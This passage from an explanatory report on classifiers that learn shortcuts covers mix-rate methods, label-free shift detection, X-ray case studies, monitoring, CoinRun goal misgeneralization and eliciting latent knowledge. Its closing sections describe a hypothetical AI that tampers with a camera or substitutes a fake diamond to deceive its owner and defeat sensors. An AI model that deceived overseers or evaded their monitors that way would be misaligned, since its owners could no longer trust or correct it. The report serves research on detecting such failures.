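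**DivDis passes only if the concepts are statistically independent on the unlabeled data.** Only then is its mutual information term zero. Suppose the first concept gives label 1 to a share *a* of the inputs and the second to a share *b*. If they are independent, they disagree on a share

*r*\* = *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*).

Conversely, *r* = *r*\* only if the concepts are independent. The mix rate always equals *a* + *b* − 2 × (share of inputs that both concepts label 1), so for fixed *a* and *b*, only the overlap of independent concepts gives *r* = *r*\*. The value of *r*\* is 0.5 when both concepts split the inputs evenly, and also in the bird data, where *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5.

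With unbalanced labels, the suitable mix rate can be quite different from 0.5. In the version of CelebA that Daniels and colleagues used, hair color and gender are confounded in training. At a mix rate of 0.5, dark-haired women make up 49% of the unlabeled pictures and blond men 1%. The two concepts would be independent at a rate *r*\* of 0.59, so DivDis does not quite pass. Raising the mix rate to 0.75 also changes *a* and *b*, which moves *r*\* to 0.75, so DivDis passes at about that rate.

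**D-BAT passes only at *r* = 1**, because the true concepts reduce its penalty to zero only when every input diverges. Pagliardini and colleagues assume this condition in the theorem that justifies their method, where the unlabeled data contain only feature combinations absent from training.

**ACE passes whenever its assumed lower bounds do not exceed the true rates.** For example, ACE might select 10 inputs for a combination of labels. If at least 10 inputs have that combination, heads that compute the true concepts rank those inputs first and incur no loss. If only 8 have it, ACE must also select 2 that don't, and the same heads incur a loss on both.

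For a worked case, take 100 unlabeled images from the benchmark whose training set pairs every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Suppose one head follows the digit and the other the vehicle, and each gives a probability of 0.99 to its chosen label. The losses on the unlabeled images are then as follows, with ACE using a separate lower bound for each unusual pairing:

| Mix rate | 0 + car | 1 + truck | 0 + truck | 1 + car | DivDis (mutual information) | D-BAT | ACE 0.5 | ACE 0.1 |
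|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.18 | 3.14 | 5.55 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.00 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The heads are equally correct in every row. At a mix rate of 0.2, ACE 0.5 selects 25 images for each unusual pairing but finds only 10 of each, so 30 of its 50 selections are ordinary images on which the heads should agree. ACE 0.1 avoids this problem because it selects only five images for each pairing.

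A very low bound is not necessarily the safest choice, even if it looks that way from the table, because passing the test does not guarantee that training finds the right concepts. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training also passes, since it has no loss on unlabeled data, yet it gives the heads no reason to differ. Training with a bound far below the true rate is close to ordinary training. In the bird data, "bird" and "both" disagree on only 10% of pictures. With a bound of 0.1, the variant of ACE that pools the two unusual combinations gives that pair zero loss, so training does not push the heads on to "bird" and "background".

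On the bird data, the variant with separate bounds rejects the true concepts even though the total bound is correct. It splits the total of 0.5 into 0.25 for each combination, but waterbirds on land make up only 0.1. The pooled variant needs only the total to be right.

The proof also applies to the whole unlabeled set at once, whereas training uses batches. About 45% of random batches of 64 from data with *r* = 0.5 contain fewer than 32 diverging inputs. A bound of exactly 0.5 would be slightly too high for those batches, which is some reason to set it a little below the best estimate.

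### A task where the effect is visible

Benoit and colleagues show how the wrong mix rate affects a classifier in a simple two-dimensional task. The inputs are points in a square, and the candidates are straight lines through its center. The intended concept separates left from right. All labeled points lie in the upper left or lower right quadrant, so separating top from bottom fits them equally well, and the first classifier learns that concept instead. The researchers then train a second classifier with each method, using a version of DivDis that learns one classifier at a time.

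If every unlabeled point is in one of the other two quadrants (*r* = 1), D-BAT's second line is exactly the intended one. The DivDis line is tilted 45 degrees away from it, because the method looks for a classifier that disagrees with the first on only half of the points. On a test set spread evenly over the square, the tilted line is 75% accurate.

As ordinary points enter the unlabeled data, the DivDis line turns toward the intended one. Its remaining tilt is

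arctan( (2*r* − 1) / *r* ),

which is about 34 degrees at *r* = 0.75 and zero at *r* = 0.5. D-BAT goes the other way. At *r* = 0.5, its second classifier is simply the first with the labels reversed, so it gets every training example wrong. In theory this happens as soon as the unlabeled data include ordinary points throughout the region, since agreeing with complete confidence on even one of them makes the penalty infinite. In experiments with 5,000 unlabeled points, the line turned gradually instead.

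The problem remained when Benoit and colleagues replaced the linear classifiers with a more flexible one, a small neural network. D-BAT still found the intended concept only at *r* = 1, and it mislabeled training data at 0.75 and 0.5. The one-at-a-time version of DivDis found the intended concept at *r* = 0.5 without mislabeling training data.

### Experiments that vary the mix rate

The same researchers then varied how often unlabeled images of digits joined with vehicles or clothing broke the pairing seen in training. They measured the better classifier's accuracy on the vehicle or clothing in a balanced test set. D-BAT again did best at *r* = 1 and DivDis at *r* = 0.5. Each method's accuracy fell sharply at other rates, by up to 30 percentage points. Neither adjusting the weight of the disagreement term nor training more classifiers made up for an unsuitable rate.

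As *r* approached 0, both methods fell to chance. This must happen if the first classifier follows the digit, because at *r* = 0 the unlabeled images contain nothing that separates the vehicle from the digit.

The effect was much smaller on photographs of celebrities, with hair color as the intended concept and gender as the misleading one:

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis, one classifier at a time |
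|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0.0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

The order is as predicted, but choosing the wrong one of the two nonzero rates lowers accuracy by less than two points. With no diverging inputs, accuracy was still well above 50%. A network that relies partly on hair and partly on gender could reach this average accuracy while doing badly on some groups. Accuracy at *r* = 0 therefore falls to chance when the network ignores the intended concept entirely, but not in general.

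Daniels and colleagues tested more mix rates (0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0) on a wider range of data. They used six datasets: a grid of points, two sets of joined images, the bird pictures, the celebrity photographs and pairs of sentences. Within each dataset, they kept the relative frequency of the unusual combinations the same. They measured the gain in accuracy on both concepts over ordinary training, and averaged it over the datasets and three runs of each experiment.

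DivDis peaked at a true rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, as in the experiments by Benoit and colleagues. ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 was the best method when the true rate was 0.1 but lost accuracy as the rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it led at rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates. For good results, the lower bound therefore has to be both correct and fairly close to the true rate.

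Two implementation choices affected how much a poor bound hurt performance. Raising the bound gradually during training substantially improved ACE 0.5 at low mix rates but made little difference to ACE 0.1. Separate bounds worked better than pooling on the three balanced datasets and worse on the three unbalanced ones, which fits the arithmetic for waterbirds on land.

The comparison may be biased because the researchers tuned the weight of each method's disagreement loss at the datasets' default mix rates, which are mostly close to 0.5, and reused it at the other rates. Pagliardini and colleagues found that D-BAT's best weight depends on how closely the unlabeled data resemble the training data, so tuning it separately at low rates might have helped. However, Daniels and colleagues saw little change in the best settings in early trials, and Benoit and colleagues found that retuning did not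 fix D-BAT's poor performance.

People who can select the unlabeled data can also control its mix. For an experiment on chest X-rays, Lee and colleagues sampled the unlabeled images so that half showed a drain and half did not. But this required drain annotations, which are missing when nobody has noticed the shortcut.

### Estimating the mix rate without labels

A person who knows the candidate concepts can estimate the mix rate by counting how many pictures in a random sample the concepts disagree on. This requires no correct labels and no classifier. With 100 pictures and a true rate of 0.1, the standard error is three percentage points.

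Daniels and colleagues propose a method for when the mix rate is unknown. They train ACE repeatedly with different lower bounds and compare the *validation loss*, which is the loss on data set aside from training, here both labeled training-type examples and unlabeled deployment inputs. ACE averages its unlabeled loss over the inputs it selects, so selecting more of them does not by itself raise the loss. In theory, the loss should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rise because ACE has to select ordinary inputs.

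For example, on the 100 joined images with a mix rate of 0.2, heads that follow the digit and the vehicle with 99% confidence have an ACE loss of 0.04 for any bound up to 0.2. The loss rises to 3.10 at a bound of 0.3, 4.64 at 0.4 and 5.55 at 0.5, so the highest bound with a low loss is the true mix rate. Real heads would adapt to each bound during training, which would probably make the rise less steep.

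The researchers tried this on four image datasets. They varied the total bound and the bound for the rarer combination, then smoothed the resulting losses into a map. The map gave a very strong signal of the true mix rate on the joined images, but only a moderately strong one on the bird and celebrity pictures. This is probably because heads trained on realistic images make more errors and are less certain, so their loss is never close to zero and has no sharp step where the bound becomes too high.

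Turning the map into a single estimate requires a rule for how much the loss may rise. Daniels and colleagues choose the highest bound whose loss is in roughly the lowest fifth, though they describe that cutoff once as a percentile and once as a share of the range. They call the cutoff ad hoc and acknowledge that they picked it knowing the true mix rates and test results. Choosing it therefore required labels, although each new estimate does not, and nobody has shown that the same cutoff works for other datasets or networks. The method also needs many training runs.

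A low loss also does not show what the heads disagree about. If half of the deployment pictures had the new camera's blue tint and the heads disagreed only on those, the loss would stay low for bounds up to 0.5, even if every bird appeared on its usual background.

Statisticians study a related problem that involves no trained heads. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) considers two unlabeled datasets that mix the same two kinds of input in different proportions, and asks what the proportions are. The bird data fit this description if the training pictures are all ordinary and the deployment pictures mix the same ordinary kind with diverging ones:

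deployment distribution = (1 − *r*) × ordinary distribution + *r* × diverging distribution.

Anyone who knew *r* could subtract the ordinary part and recover the distribution of the diverging pictures. But the equation alone does not determine *r*, because a larger value also fits if the "diverging" part includes some ordinary pictures. Estimating *r* therefore requires assuming that the two kinds are sufficiently distinct. The blue tint would also distort the estimate, because tinted pictures with the usual pairing no longer match the ordinary distribution and would count as diverging. Daniels and colleagues similarly warn that detectors of unfamiliar inputs could find the mix rate only if they ignored pictures that look new but still have the usual pairing.

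## Tests on natural shifts and evidence from deployed systems

In the experiments above, researchers chose how often the unlabeled inputs would break the pairing seen in training. A hospital that installs a classifier can't control which patients arrive, and it may want a warning after the first ten or twenty, before anyone has confirmed their diagnoses. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a test for this situation. Detectron adapts Rejectron, the PQ learning algorithm, to ordinary neural networks and decision trees, and gives one result for the whole sample.

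### How Detectron works

The test needs the deployed classifier, its labeled training data and a small sample of unlabeled deployment inputs.

1. Train a new classifier of the same type to match the labels on the training data and to contradict the deployed classifier on the sample.
2. Set aside the inputs on which it succeeds, and train another new classifier to contradict the deployed one on the rest. Continue until there are five new classifiers or no inputs are left.
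3. Compute the disagreement rate, which is the share of the sample that at least one new classifier labels differently from the deployed one.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on 100 samples of the same size from held-out data that follow the training distribution.
5. Raise an alarm if the rate for the deployment sample is higher than 95% of the rates from step 4. This keeps false alarms at about 5%.

Agreement on the training data has priority. In a sample of *m* inputs, each contradiction has a weight of 1/(*m* + 1), while each training example has a weight of 1. Contradicting all of a ten-input sample is therefore worth 10/11, less than getting one more training example right. This weighting replaces Rejectron's method of copying the training examples, which is impractical for large datasets.

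Step 4 is necessary because a flexible network can learn to contradict almost anything. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained new networks for long enough on photographs, the rate of contradiction approached 100% on both familiar and unfamiliar ones. The gap between the two rates was largest after about 50 batches of training and then shrank. A raw count of contradictions therefore means little on its own. Six contradictions out of ten would be alarming if familiar inputs rarely produced more than three, but unremarkable if they often produced seven.

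Detectron also counts contradictions on the same inputs it used for training, which inflates the rate. Splitting the sample would avoid this but leave only five of ten inputs for the count. Detectron instead keeps the sample whole and runs the same procedure on the held-out samples, so that memorization inflates both rates.

### Results on three natural shifts

Ginsberg and colleagues tested three changes of setting that nobody had designed around a known shortcut:

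- **CIFAR-10.1** is a newer collection of photographs in the same ten categories as the training set, CIFAR-10. The classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 77%.
- **Camelyon17** contains images of lymph-node tissue, some with cancer. The training images came from three hospitals and the deployment images from another. Accuracy fell from 93% to 81%.
- **UCI Heart Disease** contains patient records. The training records came from Cleveland and Hungary, and the deployment records from Switzerland and Long Beach. The AUC of a tree-based classifier fell from 0.88 to 0.70. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

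For each shift, the experiment used 100 test sets of 10 inputs, 100 of 20 and 100 of 50. The table gives the share of test sets that raised an alarm, with the false alarm rate held at 5%. The entropy version of Detectron replaces the disagreement rate with a measure of how uncertain the classifiers' averaged predictions are. "Best other method" is the highest score among seven alternatives, chosen separately for each column.

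| Shift | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| | Detectron, entropy | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| | Best other method | 33% | 52% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | Detectron, disagreement | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| | Detectron, entropy | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | Best other method | 42% | 62% | 89% |
| Heart disease | Detectron, disagreement | 24% | 57% | 82% |
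| | Detectron, entropy | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| | Best other method | 15% | 51% | 98% |

Detectron nearly always detected the shift with ten tissue images but usually missed it with ten photographs. Its lead on ten photographs could be chance, since the standard errors are about five points. Accuracy fell by similar amounts, 10 points on the photographs and 12 on the tissue images, so the size of the drop doesn't explain why the tissue shift was easier to detect. The slides from the new hospital have visibly higher contrast, which may have made it easy for the new classifiers to treat them differently.

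### What an alarm shows

An alarm means the training labels did not determine the answers on these inputs, at least for classifiers of this type, but it does not show which feature is responsible. On Camelyon17, the new classifiers might have disagreed about a real sign of cancer or only about contrast, a feature like the blue tint of a camera, which some heads exploit.

An alarm also does not show which concept the deployed classifier learned. As with Rejectron, a sample of ten sparrows on lakes should produce the same result whether the deployed network follows the bird or the background, because in either case a new network can follow the other concept.

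The contradicted inputs are still a good place for a person to start looking for errors. On the photographs, as the number of new classifiers grew, accuracy rose on the inputs that none of them had contradicted, so the contradicted inputs were more often misclassified.

A missing alarm is harder to interpret. If the deployment pictures keep the usual pairing, a background classifier makes no errors on them and so triggers no alarm. But Detectron can also miss real errors if the type of classifier is too simple. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points whose correct boundary is curved. No straight line could fit the training points and also classify the new points differently from the deployed line, so the test missed the errors.

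Members of the same group later addressed two practical drawbacks, the need to keep training data and to train new classifiers in deployment, in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025). Their method, D3M, replaces the network's final layer with a probability distribution over possible final layers. It draws many versions from this distribution, records the largest disagreement between any version and the average prediction, and compares that figure with figures from held-out data. With ten inputs, D3M detected the shift 89% of the time on Camelyon17, 40% on CIFAR-10.1 and 38% on the heart records. The comparison with Detectron probably favors D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed a 10% false alarm rate, while their figures for Detectron match its results at a 5% rate.

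A network trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days did about as well on later records, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. Another network, trained on adults aged 18 to 52, did worse when patients from other age groups were added. D3M detected this change, but the alarm did not show which patient characteristics the network had misused.

### Estimating error from disagreement

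Disagreement can also give an estimate of how many errors a classifier makes. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes a method that Rosenfeld and Garg published in 2023. Let *D*(*f*, *c*) be the share of inputs on which the classifier *f* and another rule *c* disagree. The error of *f* is its disagreement with the correct rule *y*, so

deployment error = training error + [ *D*(*f*, *y*) in deployment − *D*(*f*, *y*) in training ].

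Nobody can compute the bracket without deployment labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic *c* to make the same difference as large as possible. If the critic's difference is at least as large as the correct rule's, then

deployment error ≤ training error + [ *D*(*f*, *c*) in deployment − *D*(*f*, *c*) in training ],

plus an allowance for finite samples.

Suppose that in the bird data, *f* follows the background and the critic learns "bird". They never disagree in training but disagree on half of the deployment pictures, so the bound is 50%. The actual error is 50% if people wanted the bird and zero if they wanted the background. The bound is valid in both cases, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

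The bound can fail if training finds a weak critic. In deployment, "bird" and "background" disagree on landbirds on water (40% of all pictures) and waterbirds on land (10%). A critic that learned "both" would disagree with "background" only on the landbirds on water. The bound would then be 40%, below the actual error of 50% if the intended concept is "bird". Training also maximizes a smooth substitute for the disagreement difference. Unless that substitute is consistent, improving it may not lead to the strongest critic, even with unlimited data.

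Inputs that appear in both training and deployment cause a further problem, because the critic has to agree with *f* on them as training inputs and disagree with it on them as deployment inputs. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) estimate where the two distributions overlap and limit the disagreement there. Their bound predicted performance better than Rosenfeld and Garg's on a range of benchmarks. D-BAT has a similar problem with ordinary pictures in its unlabeled data.

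A recent theoretical proposal asks for a classifier with a good guarantee from the start. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) looks for a classifier *h* such that, for every rule *f* in the class,

*D*(*h*, *f*) in deployment ≤ training error of *f* + a small amount.

"Bird" and "background" both have zero training error in the fully confounded pictures but disagree on half of the deployment pictures. Every classifier therefore disagrees with at least one of them on at least 25% of the deployment pictures, so the "small amount" is at least 0.25, which matches the lower limit on average error derived earlier. A classifier can reach 0.25 by following the bird on half of the pictures in each unusual cell and the background on the other half, so the safest classifier by this standard matches none of the candidate concepts.

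### Two chest X-ray classifiers

In well-documented cases from medical imaging, researchers traced a classifier's errors to a likely shortcut. The two cases below involve research classifiers, not commercial products.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network built to detect collapsed lungs. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. The radiologist then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without them. Since 80% of the cases had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated.

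Labels and inspection together exposed this problem, since the radiologist would not have had a list of errors to review without diagnoses. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a more automatic method, which grouped the images of collapsed lungs by the network's internal features and picked out groups with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. But the method still needed diagnoses to compute the error rates and a person to recognize the drains.

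The gap in AUC is strong evidence of a weakness, but it does not prove that the network detects drains, because untreated collapses may also be harder to see. X-rays with a drain but no collapsed lung would provide a more direct test. These are harder to find than pictures of a duck in a forest, because almost anyone can recognize a duck, but deciding whether a lung has collapsed is the diagnosis itself. Identifying these X-rays therefore requires the labels that an observer hoped to do without.

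Drain annotations are also scarce. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) needed test sets with every combination of drain and collapsed lung, but CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, doesn't record drains. The researchers trained a separate drain detector on a small annotated subset, used it to label the rest and discarded the images on which it was uncertain.

The other classifier detects pneumonia. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sites together but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The drop was statistically significant, but the Indiana figure is uncertain because that set had only 39 cases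 of pneumonia.

Comparing the sites suggested a cause. Within Mount Sinai the AUC was 0.805, and within NIH it was 0.733, both well below the combined figure. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the combined set. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC, both training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
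|---|---|---|
| 5% at each hospital | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the label, the network did better on data from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on data from other hospitals, which is good evidence that it used signs of the hospital. Those signs do improve predictions on the combined data, so this case is closer to the structural failure D'Amour and colleagues describe than to the fully confounded bird example.

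Labels from a new site showed that the pneumonia classifier performed worse there, and the controlled training sets linked the drop to the hospital. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for over 99.9% of the X-rays from the two training sites. Heatmaps showed that this network responded to a metal token that technicians place beside the patient and to many other parts of the image, but they did not show that the pneumonia classifier used the token. Unlabeled images with hospital names attached could show that the hospital was recognizable, but not that the pneumonia classifier relied on that information.

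### Monitoring classifiers in hospitals

Systematic checks after deployment are still uncommon. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for these checks. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe the monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic and note that few such reports exist.

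Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five networks to detect bleeding in the brain and compared them with an FDA-cleared product on 2,919 scans. The product was wrong on 592 scans, and on 138 of those all five networks made the same mistake. The mistakes mostly involved very faint bleeding or features that resembled it. All six systems could also agree because they had learned the same shortcut, so agreement is weak evidence that a classifier follows the intended concept.

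Fang and colleagues linked agreement to particular features, but radiologists first had to annotate 281 scans by hand. In scans with bleeding, the volume of blood mattered most. In scans without it, brain volume, patient age and image rotation were the strongest predictors. These features help explain when the systems agree, but not which concept the product computes.

A monitor can also respond to changes that don't affect the classifier's outputs. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of two chest X-ray networks in directions that left their outputs unchanged. A monitor of the internal features raised an alarm in all six trials, and a monitor of the outputs raised none. When the researchers altered the images with blur, noise and other changes, the alarm rate was 97% for the feature monitor and 52% for the output monitor.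 Shifts in the average output were the best predictor of harm to the accuracy of the networks' probabilities, but they predicted losses in AUC worse than a simple baseline.

These monitors, like Detectron, D3M and the error bounds, can work without deployment labels, but none identifies the concept the classifier learned. They produce an alarm, a confidence level or an estimate of error, and somebody still has to find the cause. According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), most methods for correcting a failing medical classifier apply a preset remedy without first diagnosing the cause. If the classifier had learned to detect drains, retraining it on newer X-rays from the same wards, where most patients with collapsed lungs still have drains, would probably produce another drain detector.

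## Concepts that agree on everything seen so far and diverge later

Suppose that in the last 1,000 pictures a bird classifier received, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. The classifier's outputs on these pictures can't show whether it classifies by the bird or by the background. But since the two concepts agree on all 1,000 pictures, they probably diverge only rarely in a stream like this one.

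How useful that limit is depends on why no diverging input has appeared. Such inputs may be rare, or impossible until something in the world changes. The concepts may also differ over a fact that the input doesn't show, in which case no input can distinguish them.

### An upper bound on the mix rate

The formula for planning a sample also works in reverse. Here *n* is known, so the observer solves for the largest mix rate that would still leave a record this clean at least 5% of the time:

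(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≥ 0.05, so *r* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For 1,000 pictures, this 95% upper bound is 0.3%. Any higher mix rate *r* would have produced at least one diverging picture more than 95% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that *r* is below 0.3%, because that probability also depends on how plausible each rate was before the pictures were seen. At a rate of 0.3%, a service that labels a million pictures a day could still receive 3,000 diverging ones daily.

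The bound holds only if the person checking the pictures recognizes every diverging one. If they recognize only a share *q*, they notice diverging pictures at a rate of *qr*, and the bound on *r* becomes 3/(*qn*). After 1,000 pictures, someone who misses half of the diverging ones can conclude only that *r* is below 0.6%, and someone who can't recognize any has no bound.

The deployment distribution also has to stay the same. If the mix rate varied while the pictures were arriving, the bound still holds for the average rate, because for any given average, a clean record is most likely when the rate is constant. But the recent rate could be much higher than the average. For example, if the rate was zero for the first 900 pictures and 2.9% for the last 100, the average is 0.29%, and the chance of a clean record is still just over 5%.

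The record so far puts no bound on *r*′, the mix rate in later pictures. The probability of the record does not depend on *r*′, so it is the same whether *r*′ is 0 or 1. If waterbirds have never appeared on land but will start to next spring, a million winter pictures will not reveal this any better than a thousand. An observer who expects later pictures to resemble earlier ones needs a reason from outside the record, such as knowledge of the camera, the lake and the birds.

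### Rare but already possible

Wood ducks nest in tree holes, so a camera near a wooded lake might photograph a duck among trees once in every 2,000 pictures. At that rate, 1,000 pictures have a 61% chance of including none. A picture on which the concepts diverge is already possible, though, and an observer who keeps watching will probably see one.

Monitoring works well here. Before deployment, people name the candidate concepts, here "bird" and "background". They then run two programs on each incoming picture, one that recognizes birds and one that recognizes backgrounds. When the programs' outputs imply different labels, the system holds the classifier's decision until a person has looked at the picture. If the classifier exactly follows one of the two concepts, its output on that picture shows which one before anyone has acted on a wrong label.

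The main drawback is false alarms. If the recognition programs wrongly flag a conflict in 1% of ordinary pictures, a person has to review about 20 false alarms for each picture that really shows a duck among trees.

One diverging picture after 1,000 ordinary ones is unremarkable. But even at a mix rate of 0.3%, the chance of two or more diverging pictures in the next ten is only about 0.04%, so a cluster like that suggests that the stream has changed.

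### Divergence that waits for a change in the world

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the best-known example of two concepts that agree until a certain date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. No emerald has to change color to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Their predictions differ for an emerald first examined after *t*, which would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

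A classifier given dated photographs of stones could compute either concept. A million green emeralds examined before *t* would give an upper bound of 0.0003% on the mix rate. But if emeralds stayed green, every emerald first examined after *t* would be a diverging input.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a time, since which words need a time in their definitions depends on the language a speaker starts from. He introduced a second word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if someone examines them before *t* and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise.

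Goodman's solution was *entrenchment*. People have made far more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses have the same record, the one with the better-entrenched word overrides the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an account of how people choose, not as a proof that they will be right. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that entrenchment does not solve the problem.

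For classifiers, entrenchment is better evidence about what people intended than about what a network learned. Nobody who asks for a classifier of green stones means grue ones. But which concept a network learns depends on its inductive bias, which need not favor the concepts people habitually use.

### The coin at the end of the level

The video game CoinRun shows this kind of mismatch. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it, using a neural network that receives the screen image and chooses the next move. The agent started at the left of each level and had to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same reward in every training level. These are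 goals rather than labels, but they were perfectly confounded, just as "bird" and "background" were.

When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This happened consistently across several training runs with different random seeds.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and showed how misleading a simple success rate can be. The agent trained on 100,000 levels and then collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. This is weak evidence of even a partial preference for coins, because a baseline program that only cycled through rightward moves and jumps collected the coin in 55.50%. The coin was often in the way. The researchers suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid dangers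 and not get stuck. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

The coin may still have influenced the agent somewhat. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often.

Moving the coin still left open whether the agent was heading for the end wall or simply going right, because both goals produce the same behavior. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, so by the 3/*n* bound it would stop there less than about 2.6% of the time in levels like these. The critic, the part of the same network that estimates how much reward is still to come, had learned a different rule from the same training. It gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was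 visible made no discernible difference to those values.

Other games in the same study produced similar failures:

- **Color or shape.** An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.
- **Keys or chests.** An agent received a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them. No new kind of object had appeared.

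A few exceptions in training can be enough to prevent the problem. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins everywhere. But the amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze where the goal was placed within a region around the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to make that region quite large before the agent stopped relying on location.

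*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls the general condition for such failures "goal-environment ambiguity". Training is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both under every training distribution. The paper proves that if a training method can return any of these policies, it may return one that pursues the wrong goal outside those distributions. The proof does not show how likely this is, because real training methods are more likely to return some of these policies than others. In CoinRun, training consistently produced policies that pursued the wrong goal.

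A monitor can't predict when the coin will move, but if people have named "coin" and "right end" as candidates, it can flag the first level where the two are in different places. People could also move the coin themselves beforehand, as in these experiments. After a change like this, a monitor may have to hold every decision, because every new input may be one on which the concepts diverge. From time *t* on, a monitor for "green" and "grue" would hold the decision on every new emerald. People could then release all of these decisions by choosing which concept they want.

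### States of the world that produce the same input

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system controls many devices and looks for actions that it predicts will make the camera show a good result. The owner can check the camera but can't follow the more complicated plans. Some of those plans might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one.

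Consider a classifier that receives only the camera image. "The image shows a diamond" is a rule about inputs, but "a diamond is in the vault" is a rule about the world, and a real diamond and a perfect image of one get different labels under it. No amount of input data can separate the two rules if they differ only in such cases:

1. Take any history of the vault, and replace each moment with a perfect false image by one in which a real diamond produces the same image.
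2. The inputs are unchanged, so the classifier's outputs are too, and the record fits both histories however long it is.

The 3/*n* bound doesn't help, because *n* identical images are compatible with a real diamond being there all the time, half the time or never. The same problem can arise without a thief. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a jammed wind gauge that reads "no wind" both on calm days and in storms.

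Monitoring therefore requires another source of information. A scale under the diamond could expose a fake of the wrong weight, and the system could withhold its decision when the scale and image conflicted. But the same proof applies to any fake that matches both the image and the weight. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors, including cameras pointed at each other, but worry that a sufficiently capable system could defeat them all. A later post from the Alignment Research Center considers using AI to help design sensors or experiments that would reveal tampering. It also describes counterexamples that would probably defeat the approaches it discusses.

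Sometimes a new instrument does settle the question. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, whose position astronomers had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in September 1846.

### When the classifier has more information than the observer

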